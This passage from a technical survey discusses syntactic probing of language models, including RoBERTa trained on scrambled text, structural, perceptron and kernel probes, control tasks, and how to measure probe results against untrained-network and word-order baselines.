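Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained several versions of RoBERTa-base on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. Like BERT, RoBERTa is trained to fill in hidden words and uses learned position vectors. The table shows what each kind of scrambling could do to the example sentence.

| Training text | Example |
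|---|---|
| Natural | the dog near the trees barks |
| Shuffled words | trees the barks dog the near |
| Shuffled pairs | barks the trees the dog near |
| Frequency only | of said the company in was |

Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence so that none stayed in its original position. In a second version, they joined neighbouring words into pairs at random until no two single words stood side by side, then shuffled the pairs and the leftover words. Two further versions kept groups of three and four words together. For the frequency-only text, they drew words from the whole corpus in proportion to their frequency, keeping multi-word names intact. A model trained on this text cannot learn which words occur together, except inside those names.

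Training each model took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs. Sinha and colleagues trained each version three times with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

After further training on standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the shuffled-word model scored on average only 3.3 points below the natural-text model. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) reports similarly small differences on word analogies between models trained on natural and shuffled text.

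### What the parsing probes recovered

Sinha and colleagues then froze the models and trained probes to find each word's head. One was linear, and the other was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can also learn non-linear patterns. The table gives UAS on PTB and on English web text annotated under UD, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Training text | PTB, MLP | PTB, linear | UD, MLP | UD, linear |
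|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 66.5 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| Shuffled groups of four | 85.6 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 2.0 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 65.6 ± 2.0 |
| Shuffled groups of three | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 66.1 ± 1.7 | 77.8 ± 3.1 | 64.9 ± 2.6 |
| Shuffled pairs | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 64.7 ± 2.5 | 78.2 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 2.3 |
| Shuffled words | 79.4 ± 1.0 | 57.2 ± 2.8 | 69.3 ± 6.0 | 56.2 ± 5.1 |
| Frequency only | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 57.3 ± 1.4 | 74.2 ± 0.9 | 65.7 ± 7.4 |

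On PTB, shuffling individual words lowered scores by seven to ten points, well beyond the spread across seeds. Keeping pairs of words together recovered about 70 percent of that loss with the MLP probe and about 80 percent with the linear one. This makes sense because about half of PTB's links join neighbouring words, and shuffling in pairs keeps many of those neighbours together. The differences between natural text and text shuffled in larger groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

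The frequency-only model did as well as the shuffled-word model on PTB, so learning which words share a sentence did not help the probes find heads. It did help them identify parts of speech, where the linear probe reached 84.2 percent with the frequency-only model, 87.8 with shuffled words and 93.1 with natural text.

A score of about 80 from a model that has seen only random words reflects the probe more than the model. The probe trained on nearly 40,000 parsed sentences in their natural order, with position vectors to mark that order, so it could itself learn where heads tend to be. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a full parser, the gap disappeared. The parser scored 95.4 with the model trained on natural text, 95.9 with the one trained on shuffled words and 95.8 with the one trained on frequency-only text. They suspected that the parser did most of the learning itself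 and made little use of RoBERTa's vectors.

Tests on whole sentences gave mixed results. On the tree-depth task from Conneau and colleagues, the shuffled-word model was 40.2 percent accurate and the natural-text model was 36.0 percent accurate. But when the task was to detect that two neighbouring words had swapped places, the natural-text model did better, with 81.8 percent accuracy compared with 58.4 percent for the shuffled-word model.

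### Agreement tests without a probe

Sinha and colleagues also tested the models' own predictions. In "the dog near the trees ___", a model that has identified the subject should give "barks" a higher probability than "bark". This test uses no probe, so the model can't learn what word order means from annotated trees.

They used sentences from Wikipedia in which another noun stands between subject and verb, pairs of constructed sentences that differ in one word, and nonsense sentences made by replacing words with random ones of the same type. Most correct answers in the Wikipedia and nonsense sets were singular, which favoured weak models that preferred singular forms, so they rebalanced both sets. Guessing scores 50 percent.

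| Training text | Wikipedia | Constructed | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 91.2 ± 2.6 | 88.1 ± 6.5 | 68.7 ± 11.6 |
| Shuffled groups of four | 66.9 ± 3.2 | 70.7 ± 12.5 | 69.5 ± 4.9 |
| Shuffled pairs | 61.3 ± 3.1 | 74.0 ± 14.3 | 60.2 ± 7.6 |
| Shuffled words | 59.0 ± 1.8 | 70.7 ± 11.6 | 68.1 ± 14.4 |
| Frequency only | 65.4 ± 7.1 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 24.3 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the natural-text model leads the shuffled-word model by 32 points, about four times its lead with the MLP probe. The contrast is even sharper for the model trained on shuffled groups of four words, which matched the natural-text model under the linear probe on PTB but is 24 points behind it here.

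The models score similarly on the nonsense sentences, but these scores are hard to interpret. In the sentences with no intervening noun, the natural-text model gave the correct verb form a probability 2.4 percentage points higher on average than the wrong one. For the shuffled-word model the difference was 0.03 points, so its "right" answers often come from comparing two tiny probabilities.

These tests may somewhat exaggerate what the scrambled models lack, because natural sentences are unfamiliar to them. Still, choosing between "dog" and "trees" as the subject requires the model itself to use word order, whereas in the parsing tests the probe could use it instead.

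### Word order that survives shuffling

Even the shuffled-word model retains information about word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression to predict a word's position in an ordinary sentence from the word's final-layer vector. The regression explained 68 percent of the variance in position for the natural-text model and 60 percent for the shuffled-word model. It explained 3 percent for a version that Sinha and colleagues had trained without position vectors.

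Some of this is expected because RoBERTa adds a position vector to every word, whatever text it trained on. But training also shaped those vectors. In the shuffled-word model, nearby positions had more similar vectors than distant ones, at least over short ranges, so the scrambled text must have contained some information about which positions were close together.

Abdou and colleagues found that one such clue remained because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before RoBERTa split the rarer ones into pieces. If RoBERTa splits "treebank" into "tree" and "bank", the two pieces stay next to each other in the right order, so the model can learn to predict one from the other by looking at the neighbouring position.

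Shuffling also leaves some neighbours together by chance. In a sentence of n words, the probability that a word still directly follows its original predecessor is roughly 1/n, which is about 5 percent for 20 words but more than 20 percent for five.

Sentence length was the last clue. High positions occur only in long sentences, and some words are more common in long sentences than in short ones. To test whether this was enough to produce a pattern in the position vectors, Abdou and colleagues trained small models on randomly drawn words. No pattern developed when all sentences used the same vocabulary, but one did when the words in short and long sentences came mostly from different halves of it.

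These clues are mainly about neighbouring words, and Abdou and colleagues found a matching result for parse trees. When they used a simple probe on English web text, the model trained on shuffled words came closest to the one trained on natural text for links between adjacent words.

Another concern is that Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could be rearranged in the same way. *Anything Goes?* (2025) notes that another fixed rule can reverse this kind of shuffle. To address the problem, Sinha and colleagues trained another model with varying seeds. It did about as well as the original on most language tasks and better on two, which suggests that the original had not gained much by undoing the shuffle. They did not compare the two models on the parsing probes.

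Kallini and colleagues, in *Mission* (2024), shuffled each sentence at random in some training texts, and in others used the same shuffle for all sentences of the same length. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), trained larger models on both kinds of text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, perplexity was 22 percent higher on the fixed shuffle than on natural text, and 34 percent higher on the random one. With 14 billion parameters, the gap shrank to 17 percent for the fixed shuffle and grew to 39 percent for the random one.

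Larger models seem better at learning a fixed shuffle, so using one is a poor way to remove word order from their training. Jia and colleagues' models cannot serve as controls for parsing probes because they were trained on natural text before the scrambled versions.

### A score no better than chance

Vigneaux and colleagues applied the structural probe to Sinha and colleagues' shuffled-word model. The model's UUAS on PTB was between 8.4 and 9.3 at all 13 depths they tested, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. They concluded that the model does not recover dependency trees at any depth, and that information about which words share a sentence cannot explain their results on other models.

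The score is surprisingly low even for a model that learned no syntax. Random trees, which match a given link in an n-word sentence with probability 2/n, scored 9 in Hoover and colleagues' tests. The chain scores 49, and ELMo's input vectors, which contain no position information, score 27. The shuffled model's input layer contains both word and position vectors, so it should do better than chance or word identity alone. Vigneaux and colleagues also found that the probe's success hardly varied with linear distance, which is the pattern random trees would produce.

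The type of probe is one possible explanation. Sinha and colleagues' probes score each word as a possible head of each other word, while the structural probe has to fit every tree with a single distance. But their linear probe reached a UAS of 57.2 on the same version of the model and the same treebank. A correct head is also a correct undirected link, so scoring those predictions by UUAS would hardly bring the score down to near 9. The structural probe also isn't generally worse at finding links in PTB. It reached 77.6 on GPT-2 in Vigneaux and colleagues' tests, while the linear probe reached 66.5 on natural-text RoBERTa. The models and metrics differ, but a weakness in the structural probe that lowers the score by nearly 50 points only for the shuffled model would need a specific cause.

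The information might instead be present in a form that the structural probe's linear map cannot use. Abdou and colleagues used regression to find a direction in the vector space that tracks word position, which makes this less likely. But that direction alone would not reproduce the chain. With an R² of 0.60, the typical error is √(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, times the standard deviation of the positions. If that standard deviation is six, the error is about four positions, which is enough to put many neighbouring words in the wrong order.

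The argument is stronger at the input layer. A linear map can recover the chain there if the position vectors are linearly independent and the map can separate them from the word vectors. Even if it could not recover the chain, it should still be able to learn that articles tend to link to nouns, so the limits of a linear map do not plausibly explain a chance-level score at this layer.

The most likely remaining explanation seems to be a fault in extracting the vectors or training the probe. Loading the wrong weights probably would not explain the scores, since probes recover many links even from random networks. But if the vectors were assigned to the wrong words, in a way that varied from sentence to sentence, the probe would have almost nothing to learn from and would score near chance at every depth and for links of every length. Alternatively, the training settings, which Vigneaux and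 colleagues kept the same for all models, may not have suited this model's vectors.

Their other results rule out a general fault in the treebank or the probe code, because the same procedure worked on five models. They trained only one probe at each depth, but the 13 scores were similar, so a single unlucky run is an unlikely cause. They did not probe a RoBERTa trained on natural text, so a problem specific to RoBERTa remains possible. Sinha and colleagues released such a model alongside the shuffled ones. If it also scored about 9 under the same procedure, the fault would lie in the procedure. A score near BERT's would make the shuffled model's result much harder to dismiss.

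## How the strength of the probe changes the baseline

A probe on an untrained network still recovers many links, partly because it learns from the annotated trees. A stronger probe can learn more from the same trees, which raises the untrained network's score as well as the trained one's.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested two stronger probes on PTB, with ELMo and with an untrained BiLSTM like the one in Hewitt and Manning's study. For each word, both probes score the possible heads and pick the one with the highest score. The bilinear probe scores word j as the head of word i with h_jᵀAh_i, where h_i and h_j are the words' embeddings and A is a trained matrix. The MLP computes the score with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives UUAS for the structural probe and the percentage of correct heads for the other two.

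| Probe | Untrained BiLSTM | ELMo's first layer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 59.8 | 77.0 | 17.2 |
| Bilinear | 79.9 | 89.7 | 9.8 |
| MLP | 86.5 | 92.5 | 6.0 |

The bilinear probe's matrix is the same size as the structural probe's, so the number of parameters does not explain the 20-point difference between their baselines. The bilinear probe only has to find each word's head, whereas the structural probe has to fit the distance between every pair of words. The bilinear probe can also score "dog" as the head of "the" differently from "the" as the head of "dog", while the structural probe's distance between two words is the same in both directions.

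The lead of ELMo's trained layer over the untrained one shrinks as the probe gets stronger, but partly because less room remains for improvement. With each probe, the trained layer makes 43 to 49 percent fewer errors.

A score from one probe should therefore be compared only with a baseline from the same probe. ELMo's second layer scored 84.5 with the bilinear probe and 89.5 with the MLP, which are 4.6 and 3.0 points above the untrained network's scores with the same probes. Comparing ELMo's bilinear score with the MLP's baseline of 86.5 would wrongly suggest that training had made the vectors worse.

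The chain baseline uses no probe, so its score doesn't depend on the probe's strength. If researchers compare a stronger probe only with the chain, whatever the probe itself has learned looks like extra syntax in the language model.

### The perceptron probe

The parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared with the structural probe is a structured perceptron. It predicts distances with the same formula and a matrix B of the same size, but trains B differently. Take the imperfect distances used earlier to illustrate scoring, where "barks" is 1.4 from "dog" and 1.2 from "trees" and all the other distances are exact. Training then works as follows:

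1. Find the minimum spanning tree. It attaches "barks" to "trees", and its links have a total length of 5.2.
2. Add up the predicted lengths of the treebank's links, which come to 5.4.
3. Subtract the first total from the second. The loss is 0.2.
4. Adjust B to shorten dog–barks and lengthen trees–barks. Once dog–barks is the shorter of the two, the trees match and the loss is zero.

The distance between "near" and "barks", which should be 3, could be 30 without affecting this loss. Under the structural probe's loss, that would be an error of 27. The perceptron's training can therefore focus on separating linked words from unlinked ones.

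This explains why the perceptron had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages but the lower DSpr. in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed DSpr. by counting links along the predicted trees instead of using the raw distances, the average difference shrank to 0.0006 and favoured the perceptron.

Both probes were run only on trained multilingual BERT, without a word-order chain, static vectors or an untrained network as baselines. It is therefore unclear how much of the perceptron's 11-point gain in English would also appear on vectors with no learned syntax.

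Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later ran baselines for both probes, but reported only DSpr. for the structural probe and only UUAS for the perceptron. On sentences with nonsense words, GPT-2 had a DSpr. of 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584, but its UUAS was above every baseline's. Similarly, BERT beat Fast+Pos by 20.4 UUAS points but beat the majority tree by only 0.037 DSpr. Because the probe and the metric changed together, these results do not show which one caused the difference.

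### Kernels and curved spaces

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but changed the distance formula. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives a squared distance of

2 − 2 · exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, the structural probe's distances of 1, 4 and 16 become about 0.79, 1.73 and 2.00. Since no distance can exceed 2, training gains little from moving distant words and concentrates on close ones. The table gives results for multilingual BERT on UD treebanks.

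| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr., linear | DSpr., RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For any given B, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does, so the two formulas rank all pairs of words in the same order and produce the same spanning tree and the same DSpr. A linear probe that used the kernel probe's B would match its scores exactly. The gain must come from training, which finds a different B, as it did with the perceptron. White and colleagues also penalised large values in B, which may have helped. The formula therefore does not support their inference that BERT encodes at least some syntax non-linearly, perhaps in a form suited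 to its attention mechanism, which uses a similar exponential.

The "baseline" in their study is the linear probe. They did not test a word-order chain, context-free word vectors or an untrained network, so they measured how much the probe improved but not how much of that improvement depends on BERT's training.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe and designed their own version. It applies the non-linear function to each word's vector before subtracting, so it can change the order of the distances. On English web text, it raised the UUAS of BERT's last layer from 66.7 to 69.7, but BERT-large's only from 60.1 to 60.8. As a baseline, they fed the models one word at a time to remove all context. With GPT-2, the linear probe scored fairly high across the layers, while the RBF probe's scores varied erratically.

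Chen and colleagues reran two baselines, ELMo's input vectors and position alone, with their hyperbolic probe, and neither improved as BERT did. They take this as evidence that the probe is more sensitive to syntax without being a better parser. However, their main comparison leaves out the random BiLSTM, the strongest of Hewitt and Manning's baselines.

### Rank, training data and full parsers

The rank of B limits how many independent directions a probe can use, and so how many separate facts about words it can store. Hewitt and Manning found no gain from ranks above 64 or 128, but they tested this only on trained models. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, criticised the omission of baselines. When they used linear probes to label parts of speech and grammatical relations, the simplest probes did better with vectors that encode only a word's identity than with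 BERT's.

To predict whole trees, Pimentel and colleagues used a biaffine parser, which scores every word as a possible head of every other word. They removed the recurrent layer that such parsers normally include, so the parser could not add context of its own. They also trained each version on sentences with randomly shuffled heads. Since the parser can only memorise random heads, its accuracy on those training sentences measures its complexity.

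They then plotted parsing accuracy against probe complexity and measured the area under the curve of best results. In English, the area was 0.57 for multilingual BERT, 0.40 for fastText vectors and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, BERT's area was 0.25, slightly below fastText's 0.27. BERT's advantage in English therefore does not depend on one choice of probe size. However, it includes the benefit of knowing word order, because the baselines have no position information.

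The baseline also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. Classifiers using Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks performed much worse when trained on only 1 percent of the labelled data. A baseline measured with 40,000 parsed sentences would therefore be too high for a probe trained on 400.

At the other extreme, a full parser can completely hide differences between models, as Sinha and colleagues' parser did for RoBERTa models trained on natural text and those trained on scrambled text.

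### Searching inside the network

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, wanted a probe that would extract more from a trained model while learning less by itself. They left BERT's weights unchanged but learned which ones to set to zero:

1. Give each neuron in BERT's layers a mask value between 0 and 1, and multiply its weights by that value.
2. Put a biaffine parser on top, with no recurrent layer of its own.
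3. Train the mask values and the parser together on annotated trees, with a penalty that pushes the mask values towards zero.

They compared this subnetwork probe with an MLP below the same parser, and with fine-tuning, which trains all of BERT's weights. The table gives the labelled attachment score on English UD, which is the share of words whose predicted head and relation are both correct.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained input vectors | Everything random |
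|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning brings a completely random BERT to 74.5, almost as high as the MLP probe's score on trained BERT. Trained BERT leads the version with random layers by 11 points with fine-tuning, 23 with the MLP probe and 33 with the subnetwork probe.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork probe is better than the MLP probe at finding syntax and worse at learning it. Their dependency results support the first claim much more than the second. The subnetwork probe scores ten points higher than the MLP on trained BERT, but it does no worse than the MLP when only the layers are random. It scores three points lower than the MLP on the fully random network, but with other penalty strengths it scored as high as 43.4 there, slightly above the MLP.

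The high score on trained BERT also has two possible explanations. The mask may expose a parser that was already there, or it may build one from useful parts. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masking alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks, so masks can do more than expose existing abilities. However, the surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers of trained BERT but spread evenly when the layers were random, which favours the first explanation.

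### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed another check on probes, called a control task. For dependencies, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. For example, every "dog" might attach to itself and every "the" to the last word. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its rule. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The control task tests how much a probe can memorise, unlike an untrained network, which tests how much the input and architecture supply without training on text.

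A probe can do well on selectivity and poorly against the untrained baseline, or the reverse. On ELMo's first layer, the MLP was one point less accurate at finding real heads than at the control task, so its selectivity was −1.0. But its accuracy on real heads was six percentage points higher than with the untrained network. For parts of speech, a linear probe on ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, but its accuracy of 96.6 percent was only 0.3 points higher than with the untrained network.

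Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from ELMo's second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo learned about parts of speech. With the untrained network, the probe can reach a similar score by recognising individual words. A small lead over an untrained network therefore does not prove that the trained model learned little.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) found that the tests disagreed even more. They trained a prefix of 200 vectors, placed it before the text and had GPT-2 predict a special symbol for each part of speech, instead of adding a classifier to GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent.

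| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control task | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it memorises most. But on random GPT-2 it barely beats the 12.6 scored by always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns least. All three methods also do worse on the control task when GPT-2 is random, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

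Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix may work through GPT-2's own layers, which help it when trained and hinder it when random. If so, a low score on a random network may only mean that the method needs a working network to learn. The same doubt applies to the subnetwork probe.

An untrained network is a more practical test for the structural probe than a control task. White and colleagues note that control tasks assign random behaviour to individual words, so they don't apply to recovering whole trees.

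### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the word vectors, but only the sender has the correct labels. The better the vectors predict the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit them. Their online code works as follows:

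1. Send the first 0.1 percent of the labels without using the vectors. With 49 possible dependency relations, each label costs log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits.
2. Have both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to encode the next portion. A label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 0.9 costs 0.15.
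4. Retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue until none remain.

A probe that learns quickly needs fewer bits early on, so the total code length reflects its performance across many training-set sizes. A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Both codes penalise memorisation. On ELMo's input vectors, an MLP was more accurate on a part-of-speech control task than on the real one (96.3 percent versus 93.7), but the control task needed a much longer variational code (267 kilobits versus 163).

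For dependencies, Voita and Titov gave the probe both words of each link and had it predict only the relation between them, so the results concern labelling links rather than finding them. Their random network kept ELMo's trained input vectors.

| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
| First random layer | 90.3 | 103 | 106 |
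| First trained layer | 94.0 | 80 | 74 |

The random and trained layers differ in accuracy by less than four points, but the random layer's online code is 43 percent longer. Voita and Titov therefore argue that description length separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. On this task, though, the random layer achieves about 70 percent of the trained layer's improvement over the input vectors, whether measured in accuracy or in bits saved with either code.

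## Subtracting the baseline

The simplest way to use a baseline's score, b, is to subtract it from the trained model's score, s. The difference is the model's lead. Two other comparisons use the same pair of numbers. The ratio b/s is the share of the model's score that the baseline reaches, and the error reduction,

(s − b) / (100 − b)

is the lead as a share of the links that the baseline misses. The table applies all three to BERT-base, which scored 79.8 UUAS on PTB in Hewitt and Manning's tests.

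| Baseline | UUAS | BERT-base's lead | Ratio (%) | Error reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors | 26.8 | 53.0 | 34 | 72 |
| Chain | 48.9 | 30.9 | 61 | 60 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 28.1 | 65 | 58 |
| Random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 20.0 | 75 | 50 |

The last row can be accurately described in two ways that give very different impressions. Out of 1,000 links, the random BiLSTM recovers 598 and BERT-base recovers 798. The untrained layer therefore reaches about three quarters of BERT's score, yet BERT misses only about half as many links (202 instead of 402).

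The ratio is the less useful figure, because a high baseline makes it high however well the model scores. If the baseline scores 90 out of 100, even a perfect model has a ratio of 90 percent. The random BiLSTM reaches 78 percent of the score of ELMo's first trained layer with the structural probe and 94 percent with Hewitt and Liang's MLP, but the error reduction is nearly the same with both probes.

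The random BiLSTM is a matched control only for ELMo. It has the same size and input vectors as ELMo's first layer, so ELMo's lead of 17.2 points measures what training added to that layer. BERT-base's lead of 20.0 points also includes the effects of a different architecture, more layers, different training text and input vectors that contain positions. Multilingual BERT with random attention layers is a closer match for BERT. The trained version leads it by 22.7 points in English, though on UD trees instead of PTB.

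Chi and colleagues' eleven-language averages are similar. Multilingual BERT scores 76.8, a lead of 22.0 points over the baselines' average of 54.8. The baselines therefore reach 71 percent of the model's score, and the model removes 49 percent of their errors. The error reduction ranges from 37 percent in Arabic to 63 percent in German. Languages can rank differently by error reduction than by lead. Chinese has a larger lead than French (22.1 points against 20.1) but a smaller error reduction (40 percent against 52), because its baseline misses more links.

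Error reduction assumes that a score of 100 is possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general version for probes of any kind:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple inputs predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. If annotation errors kept even ideal vectors from scoring above 95 UUAS, BERT-base would have gained 20.0 of the 35.2 points available above the random BiLSTM, or 57 percent, compared with 50 percent if the ceiling were 100.

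This fraction becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. Garg examined a published probe that predicts a chatbot user's level of education from the model's vectors. Predicting from the conversation's wording alone gave 97 percent accuracy and the probe gave 96 percent, and this difference of about one point produced a score of −24 percent. Structural-probe baselines are far enough below the ceiling to avoid this problem, but the full parsers that scored above 95 with every version of RoBERTa are too close to it.

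### What subtraction assumes

Treating a model's lead over the baseline as the amount of syntax it learned requires three assumptions, each of which can be false: the model recovers every link that the baseline recovers, it does so without using syntax, and everything it recovers beyond those links is due to syntax.

Subtracting the sum of several baseline scores counts some links twice, because the baselines overlap. A probe on static vectors may link "the" to "trees" because articles go with nouns, and the chain links them because they are neighbours. The scores of the chain and the random BiLSTM add up to 108.7, so at least 8.7 percent of the treebank's links must appear in both sets of trees. The chain's 48.9 and the 26.8 of ELMo's input vectors add up to 75.7, and subtracting that sum would leave only 4.1 points of BERT-base's score to explain. But the decaying average, which actually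 combines word identity with word order, scores only 51.7.

Two systems with the same UUAS may also recover different links. In "the dog near the trees barks", the chain gets two of the five links right, the–dog and the–trees. A model that recovered only dog–barks and near–trees would also score 40, so its lead would be zero, even though it linked the subject to its verb and the chain did not.

The scores do limit how much the trees can differ. BERT-base recovers 79.8 percent of the links and the random BiLSTM 59.8 percent, so the two must share between 39.6 and 59.8 percent of all links. Links that only BERT-base recovers therefore make up 20.0 to 40.2 percent of the total, and links that only the random network recovers make up 0 to 20.2 percent. BERT-base's 20.0-point lead is the difference between these two shares, and finding out how many links it gained requires comparing the trees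 link by link.

A model's lead over the baseline can understate or overstate how much syntax it has learned. A model that has learned that articles depend on nouns will link "the" to "trees" in both "the trees", where the chain also succeeds, and "the tall trees", where the chain fails. Subtracting the baseline removes the first link from the model's score, even though the model used syntax to recover it. The lead can overstate learned syntax when the model uses meaning to recover a link. For example, it may place "dog" close to "barks" because barking is something dogs do.

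### Choosing what to subtract

The strongest baseline differs between languages, so using the same one everywhere can distort comparisons. Farsi has the second-largest lead over the random network among Chi and colleagues' eleven languages, at 27.5 points. But the chain is the stronger baseline in Farsi, and the lead over it is only about 18 points. Farsi has the second-smallest lead when each language is compared with its stronger baseline.

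The choice of baseline also depends on the metric, since the chain beats the random network on UUAS in four of the languages but never on DSpr. If Chi and colleagues had used only the chain, their average UUAS lead would have been 28.9 points instead of 22.0.

Weaker baselines can still help to explain a score. Where no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends a nested series, in which each baseline includes all the information in the one before. In one example, a network is trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. A probe on the network's vectors identifies the state of each square with 89 percent accuracy. A baseline given only the square's location and the move number scores 62 percent. Adding who has played where, but not which discs have flipped, raises the baseline to 80 percent. This reduces the network's share of the possible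 improvement over the baseline from 72 percent to 45 percent.

ELMo's input vectors, the decaying average and the random BiLSTM roughly form such a series, since each contains more information about word order than the one before. BERT-base's error reduction falls from 72 to 58 to 50 percent along the series. The strongest baseline therefore still misses most of what the simpler ones miss.

### Information gain over static vectors

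UUAS counts a link as right or wrong, however confident the probe was. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead measure uncertainty in bits. They define the gain of a contextual vector R over a baseline c(R) as

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

T is the label to predict, such as the relation between two linked words. H(T | R) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the label once R is known. The control function c removes the context from R, leaving a static vector for the word.

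To estimate each entropy, they train a probe and average −log₂ p over the test set, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. An imperfect probe overestimates the entropy on average, so they train 50 probes for each kind of vector and keep the one that does best on validation data. This is a reason to use the strongest probe available, although researchers usually prefer simple ones.

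A small test set might include the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Both link "love" to "blind", but "love" is the subject in the first and the object in the second. Each word has the same static vector in both sentences, so the probe can't distinguish subject from object better than chance. The other two links in the test set are each between an article and its noun.

| Link | Relation | p, static | Bits | p, contextual | Bits |
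|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love – blind | subject | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| love – blind | object | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| the – dog | determiner | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| the – trees | determiner | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | | 0.09 |

The gain is 0.51 − 0.09 = 0.42 bits, all of it from the two links where context matters.

Pimentel and colleagues ran this test with multilingual BERT and fastText on UD treebanks in eleven languages. As in Voita and Titov's test, the probe received both words of each link and predicted the relation between them. The table shows results for four of the languages. The last two columns show the gain as a share of the uncertainty before the probe receives any vector, and as a share of the uncertainty left after it receives fastText vectors.

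| Language | No vectors (bits) | fastText (bits) | BERT (bits) | Gain (bits) | Share of total (%) | Share of remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 12 | 55 |
| Korean | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 9 | 47 |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 4 | 29 |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |

BERT's gain over fastText was largest in English. Pimentel and colleagues emphasise that BERT provides at most 12 percent more information than fastText, and conclude that it does not seem to encode much more syntax than a simple baseline. But fastText had already removed most of the uncertainty, and BERT removed 55 percent of what was left in English. Choosing between these figures is much like choosing between the ratio and the error reduction for UUAS. In Turkish, the gain was small by either measure.

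A model's lead also depends on how the baseline was trained. In English, 1.35 bits of uncertainty remained when the static vectors started from random numbers and learned only from the labelled data. FastText's training on raw text therefore accounts for 0.35 bits, and a lead measured over fastText does not include them.

### Why a perfect probe would find no lead

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that, in one sense, BERT's vectors cannot contain any more syntax than the sentence itself:

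1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing cannot add information about the labels.
2. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vector, so a word's vector is enough, in principle, to identify the whole sentence.
3. The vector therefore contains at least as much information about the labels as the sentence does. Together with the first step, this means that it contains exactly as much.

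With a perfect probe, the gain would measure how much context matters for the labels in a given language. It would be the same for every model that meets these conditions, however well the model predicts words. The argument also applies to an untrained network, as long as its vectors differ for every sentence. A perfect probe would recover as much from the untrained network as from the trained one, so the trained network would lose its lead.

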